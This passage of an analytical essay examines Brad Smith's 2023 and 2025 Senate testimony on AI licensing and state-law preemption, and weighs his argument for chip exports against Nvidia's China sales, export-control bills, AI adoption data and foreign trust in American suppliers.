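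In his 2023 testimony, Smith supported separate licences for developers of the most capable "frontier" models and for operators of the data centres running them. Developers might have to test these models extensively before release and notify the government before large training runs. Smith thought most other AI models needed no new legislation. He also said Congress would have to work through many details, including the effect on open-source models.

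Licensing a developer is not quite the same as government approval of each model, so the two positions don't flatly contradict each other. But in 2023 Smith also hoped that a system "evaluated as safe" in one country could qualify as safe in another, which he compared to international aviation standards, and that is hard to separate from pre-approval. In his short answer to Cruz in 2025, he gave slower innovation as the reason for caution and did not mention licensing.

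His views on adoption had changed much less. In the 2023 testimony he said that Germany invented the printing press but the Dutch and English made the most of it, and he argued that countries could gain the most from AI by adopting it rapidly and responsibly. At that time he saw licensing as compatible with fast adoption. His export proposal also has conditions similar to those in the data centre licence, covering physical security, cybersecurity and who may use the computers. By 2025 he was asking for those conditions on American chips abroad while warning against pre-approval in the United States.

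Smith still wanted some federal rules. He told Young that "you cannot be in the game if you do nothing", and used privacy law as his example. Europe had passed privacy legislation twice while the United States had no national law, so most sizable American companies followed European rules. Microsoft had been asking Congress for a comprehensive privacy law since 2005.

### The attempt to stop state AI laws

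Cruz finally asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state AI regulation, or some form of federal preemption, in which national law overrides state law. Smith answered "Yes", then said that many details remained but that the federal government should be able to lead, especially on product safety and "pre-release reviews". His answer left room for federal checks before release, despite his earlier warning.

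Smith answered "Yes" to Cruz's question without choosing between its two options. Preemption through a national safety law would replace state rules with federal ones, while a pause could leave nothing in their place for a decade. Microsoft's 20-year wait for a privacy law suggests that Congress might not fill that gap quickly.

House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws into their budget bill, which the House passed two weeks after the hearing. The Senate considered a version that tied the ban to federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. Smith's endorsement probably made little difference to either vote. He traced the idea to an article that Cruz and Phil Gramm, a former senator from Texas, had published the year before, and many governors and state attorneys general opposed the ban.

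Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband funds from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would have to win in court or persuade Congress to act. The order also asked officials to draft a national framework for Congress, with exceptions for areas such as child safety. But the lawsuits could begin before any federal standard existed, and Smith had asked for federal leadership on safety as well as relief from state laws.

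## Rival views of what decides the race, and the evidence between them

Smith's export requests depend on his claim that adoption abroad matters most in the race. Some critics think another factor matters more, while others think racing is a mistake. Nvidia wanted to apply his reasoning to China as well, which he did not do.

### Computing power and the strongest models

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, published *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* within days of the session. He complained that the senators and witnesses cared about the market shares of companies such as Nvidia and AMD instead of who has the computing power. "But race to what? Market share," he wrote. He also pointed out that AI "exports" are mainly physical chips rather than American AI services.

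That distinction matters because a chip can be in only one place. If ChatGPT answers a question from Nairobi using a data centre in Texas, the United States gains a foreign user and keeps the chip. If an American company sells the chip to a data centre in Malaysia, American developers have to rent it back to train a model on it, and the Malaysian owner has a say in who else may use it. While chips are scarce, exporting them could therefore shrink the American lead even as it raises adoption figures.

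The Malaysian owner might also rent the chip to a Chinese company. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which Nvidia isn't allowed to sell to China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export control lawyer, says this training may have happened in data centres outside China. The article doesn't describe the signs, so it suggests this training happened but doesn't prove it.

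The remote-access rule that BIS issued in November 2026 addresses this problem. According to Morrison Foerster, a data centre provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies once it gives them more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 of the GPUs used earlier to measure the Tier Two caps. CoreWeave's data centres held an average of nearly 8,000 GPUs each at the end of 2024, so a Chinese customer renting a tenth of one such site would exceed the threshold.

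Smith can fairly reply that he never proposed selling chips without conditions. His trusted operators would have to prevent diversion and deny the Chinese military access. He could add that the American electricity grid is short of capacity, and that chips waiting for a power connection in Virginia can't be used to train models. Foreign sales also help pay for the next generation of chips and models.

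The disagreement depends largely on what AI becomes. In his opening remarks to the Senate Commerce Committee, Smith said the industry was "emphatically" trying, and needed, to build machines that help people become better rather than machines that are better than people. He was describing what the industry should build, which may differ from what it will build. If AI remains a tool that helps people, its value depends on how many people use it well, and Smith's focus on users makes sense. But if AI systems come to do most of the work of improving AI, the country with the most computing power could pull away quickly, and foreign adoption would matter much less. Mowshowitz objected that nobody at the hearing seemed to consider this second possibility.

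### Adoption at home

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a general-purpose technology takes decades to raise productivity, and that the country that spreads it through the most ordinary industries gains the most. This challenges the common belief that countries rise by dominating important new industries early and collecting the profits. Ding thinks a few brilliant inventors are not enough, and he attributes much of the difference between countries to "skill infrastructure", his term for the schools, training programmes and professional standards that produce large numbers of competent engineers.

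Ding tests the theory on the same three industrial revolutions that Smith described to the Senate Commerce Committee. In the first, Britain had more mechanics who could build and adapt iron machinery. In the second, Germany was stronger in chemicals and in much of science, but American manufacturers spread machine tools more widely. The third, built on computers, is awkward for Smith's emphasis on foreign adoption. Japanese companies won huge export markets in consumer electronics and memory chips during the 1980s, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. Ding argues that Japan failed to do so despite these exports because it was slower to use computers across its own economy, partly for lack of software engineers.

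Smith's own historical examples also support this view, since none of the three depends on exports. He could answer that a television or a memory chip doesn't tie its buyer to the seller as a cloud service does. He could also say that American software companies became rich enough to dominate the third revolution partly because they sold their products worldwide. Exports and adoption at home rarely compete for the same money, so a community college course in AI and a loan to a Kenyan data centre can both go ahead.

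Judging by Microsoft's own estimates, though, adoption within the United States needs more attention. About 31.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI in the first quarter of 2026, which put the country 21st in the world, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1 percent. Singapore had 63.4 percent and Norway 48.6 percent, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

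These figures count anyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period, so a student who asked for a recipe counts as much as an engineer who redesigned a production line. Ding's theory is only about the engineer's kind of use. Microsoft also sells AI to American employers, so a low American ranking serves its commercial interests. Still, a country that builds many of the leading models but ranks 21st in using them has the weakness that Ding would worry about.

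### Objections to racing at all

Mowshowitz's more basic complaint was that the senators and witnesses used the race with China as a reason to dismiss every other consideration. He compared the mood of the hearing to the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. He also counted "almost zero mentions of any catastrophic risks". Senator Sheehy did bring up Terminator and Skynet, but as a joke. Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania asked Altman about the singularity, the idea that AI progress could run beyond human understanding. Smith mentioned biological and nuclear weapons in his answer on exports.

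Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford on how much Altman's position had changed. In an earlier Senate appearance, during the Biden administration, Altman had proposed an agency to license powerful AI systems. Smith had also supported licensing in 2023. By 2025 both men were warning against pre-approval.

Smith's first-mover claim strengthens this objection. If the first supplier to reach a country is hard to remove, each month a company spends on testing may shut it out of a market for years, and much safety work consists of taking more time. Cooperation also becomes harder, because a government has little reason to agree to a pause if it expects its rival to use the time to sign up customers.

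Smith might say that customers want safe products and that a reckless supplier will lose them. He has also accepted that safety can come before sales. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing a cybersecurity risk, used export-control law to pull two models made by the American company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from the market worldwide. Stan (2026) reports in *Brad Smith* that Smith thought Washington was right to act on the concern about Fable but had used the wrong tool. These points partly answer the worry about safety. They do less for cooperation, because his argument about adoption gives neither country a reason to join the other in slowing down.

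### Selling American chips in China

Cruz asked the witnesses what should replace the AI Diffusion Rule and, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, mentioned that Nvidia wanted no restrictions. Nvidia had no witness on the panel. Its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, made its case in April 2026, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News.

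Huang's position is close to Smith's argument extended to China. If developers in Kenya who learn CUDA will be reluctant to leave it, so will developers in China, and there are far more of them. Every Chinese company that buys from Nvidia is also a customer that Huawei doesn't have. Smith, by contrast, spoke of exporting to "American allies and friends". He stopped there for security reasons, because a Chinese buyer might pass computing power to the army. Those reasons are sound, but they mean that he too put another goal ahead of adoption.

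The US government moved towards Huang's position for about a year. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, describes the main steps. In 2025, after a summit with President Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip. In January 2026 the government began reviewing applications case by case. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from the Taiwan factory, which allowed the government to collect a 25 percent tariff. The government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

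Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China faster, three people told The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). But in July he told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

Beijing was the main obstacle. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent that August. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China. The Express Tribune reports that by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, twelve times the AI Diffusion Rule's default GPU allocation for a Tier Two country.

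Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November, a week after Huang resigned, his interim successor, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them. She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says that Beijing would rather build demand for China's own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware, according to Technopolis News. If so, Huang's plan had a problem that no American licence could fix, because a supplier can't lock in a customer whose government foresees the dependence and refuses it. This doesn't fully vindicate the supporters of tight controls, because Chinese companies clearly wanted the chips, and Beijing's wish for independence may be partly a response to the controls that Washington had imposed since 2022.

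Microsoft and Nvidia took opposite sides on at least one bill, the GAIN AI Act of 2025, which would have made chipmakers satisfy American demand before shipping to countries under an arms embargo, including China. Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic backed it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China*.

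The bill would have helped Microsoft, which buys very large numbers of Nvidia's chips, by giving it higher priority for them. One clause would also have let "trusted entities" export without a licence, according to investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025). The export plan Smith described to Cruz also relied on trusted providers. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the bill would restrict even older chips that posed no threat to national security. Congress left the bill out of that year's defence act.

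Support for tighter controls grew in 2026. A bill from Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas would require advanced chips to have location tracking, and a House committee approved a similar version 42 to 0. Another bill would press allied countries to stop selling chipmaking equipment to manufacturers in adversarial nations. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Republicans agreed to put both into the annual defence bill, which then stalled until after the November elections. Trade groups whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google lobbied against them. The groups' position is a poor guide to Microsoft's, because Microsoft broke with Nvidia in 2025.

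### Whose AI the world is using

Testing Smith's argument requires data on whose technology people use, which most adoption figures don't measure. Microsoft's headline figure for early 2026, 17.8 percent of the world's working-age population, counts users of any supplier's AI. The contest still seems open, since more than four-fifths of working-age people had not used AI in that quarter. American and Chinese suppliers' shares vary a great deal across layers of the AI stack.

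Nvidia had about 80 percent of the AI chip market in late 2025, according to investingLive. The large exception is China, where James reports that domestic chips had taken the lead by August 2026.

Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took more than 60 percent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. That figure covers all cloud computing, most of which is unrelated to AI. The US share is lower when measured by where data centres are located, at about 40 percent of world capacity according to Intrator's statement to the Senate Commerce Committee.

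**Applications.** ChatGPT was the fifth most visited website in the world in May 2025, according to figures from the traffic-tracking firm Similarweb that Altman quoted at the hearing. By the end of that year, DeepSeek's share was 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and about 43 percent in Russia, according to a Microsoft report cited in EMARKETER's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world*. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in any of those four countries, so these shares are weak evidence of how DeepSeek does when the two compete.

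Africa is a better test. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's popularity is surging there, helped by partnerships with firms such as Huawei. Smith had warned of this, though the report comes from his employer. But EMARKETER attributes DeepSeek's growth in poorer markets to its free chatbot and free models, and American chip exports would not obviously change that.

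Chinese developers do best in open-weight models. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, found in November 2025 that Chinese developers had about 17 percent of downloads over the previous year and American developers had about 16 percent.

Microsoft estimates adoption from telemetry, the usage data its own products send back, and adjusts for differences in devices, internet access and population. iAfrica rightly calls the results modelled estimates rather than a headcount. Microsoft gains if governments believe China is catching up abroad, so its DeepSeek figures should be checked independently. The download study is only a partial check, because one download may serve a million people or never be used.

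DeepSeek shows why adoption is hard to count. A company can ban the app and still adapt the open model, as Microsoft did. Suppose a Kenyan bank writes an app that uses an altered DeepSeek model, running on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's cloud. The chips and cloud service are American, the model is Chinese and the app is Kenyan. A count of DeepSeek's app users would miss the bank's customers, while a count of cloud revenue would record a win for the United States.

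Smith's question to Cruz about whose technology is most broadly adopted has no single answer in a case like this. The bank's arrangement might even suit the United States, because American companies get the revenue and DeepSeek does not get the data. If the main concern is whose values a model reflects, as Senator Young suggested, whether the arrangement suits the United States depends on what the engineers changed.

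### Whether foreign governments trust American suppliers

Smith's prepared statement says that exports depend on trust "in our products, our companies, and the country itself". The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 damaged trust in the country more than any quantitative cap had. Foreign customers who had done nothing wrong lost access because of a decision in Washington. Weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to delay the public launch of its GPT-5.6 models, with early access going only to government-vetted partners. Both restrictions had eased by July. "Without rules, businesses can't plan," Smith told Fortune that month, as quoted by Stan.

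A foreign ministry can't plan either. Some governments had begun to reduce their dependence on American technology before then. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved its civil servants off Microsoft's email software in 2025. In January 2026 the French government said its staff would replace Microsoft Teams and Zoom with a French video-calling service by 2027. The European Union wants to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years, according to Intrator's statement, although it will probably fill many of the new centres with American chips.

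Most of these examples concern office software, and a video-calling service is far easier to replace than a leading AI model. But they are still a problem for Smith's picture of a contest between two countries, because the Europeans leaving Microsoft are mostly choosing European or open-source products. A loss for the United States is therefore not necessarily a gain for China.

Microsoft had anticipated the problem. On 30 April 2025, eight days before the hearing, Smith promised that the company would go to court against any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and said it would expand its European data centre capacity by 40 percent over two years. The legal promise has some value, but Microsoft could lose in court, and it would still have to obey American law during the case.

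Trade groups now use foreign distrust as an argument against chip controls. In their September 2026 letter to Congress, they wrote that Cotton's tracking bill would reinforce the perception that American products "cannot be trusted", Roll Call reports. They have an interest in saying so, but a Polish or Indian buyer could reasonably dislike owning a chip that American law requires to report its location. The bill's supporters could answer that tracking would make it safer to sell chips abroad. Smith's plan also needs some way to prove that chips stay where American companies send them, and any method would require foreign customers to accept some American supervision.
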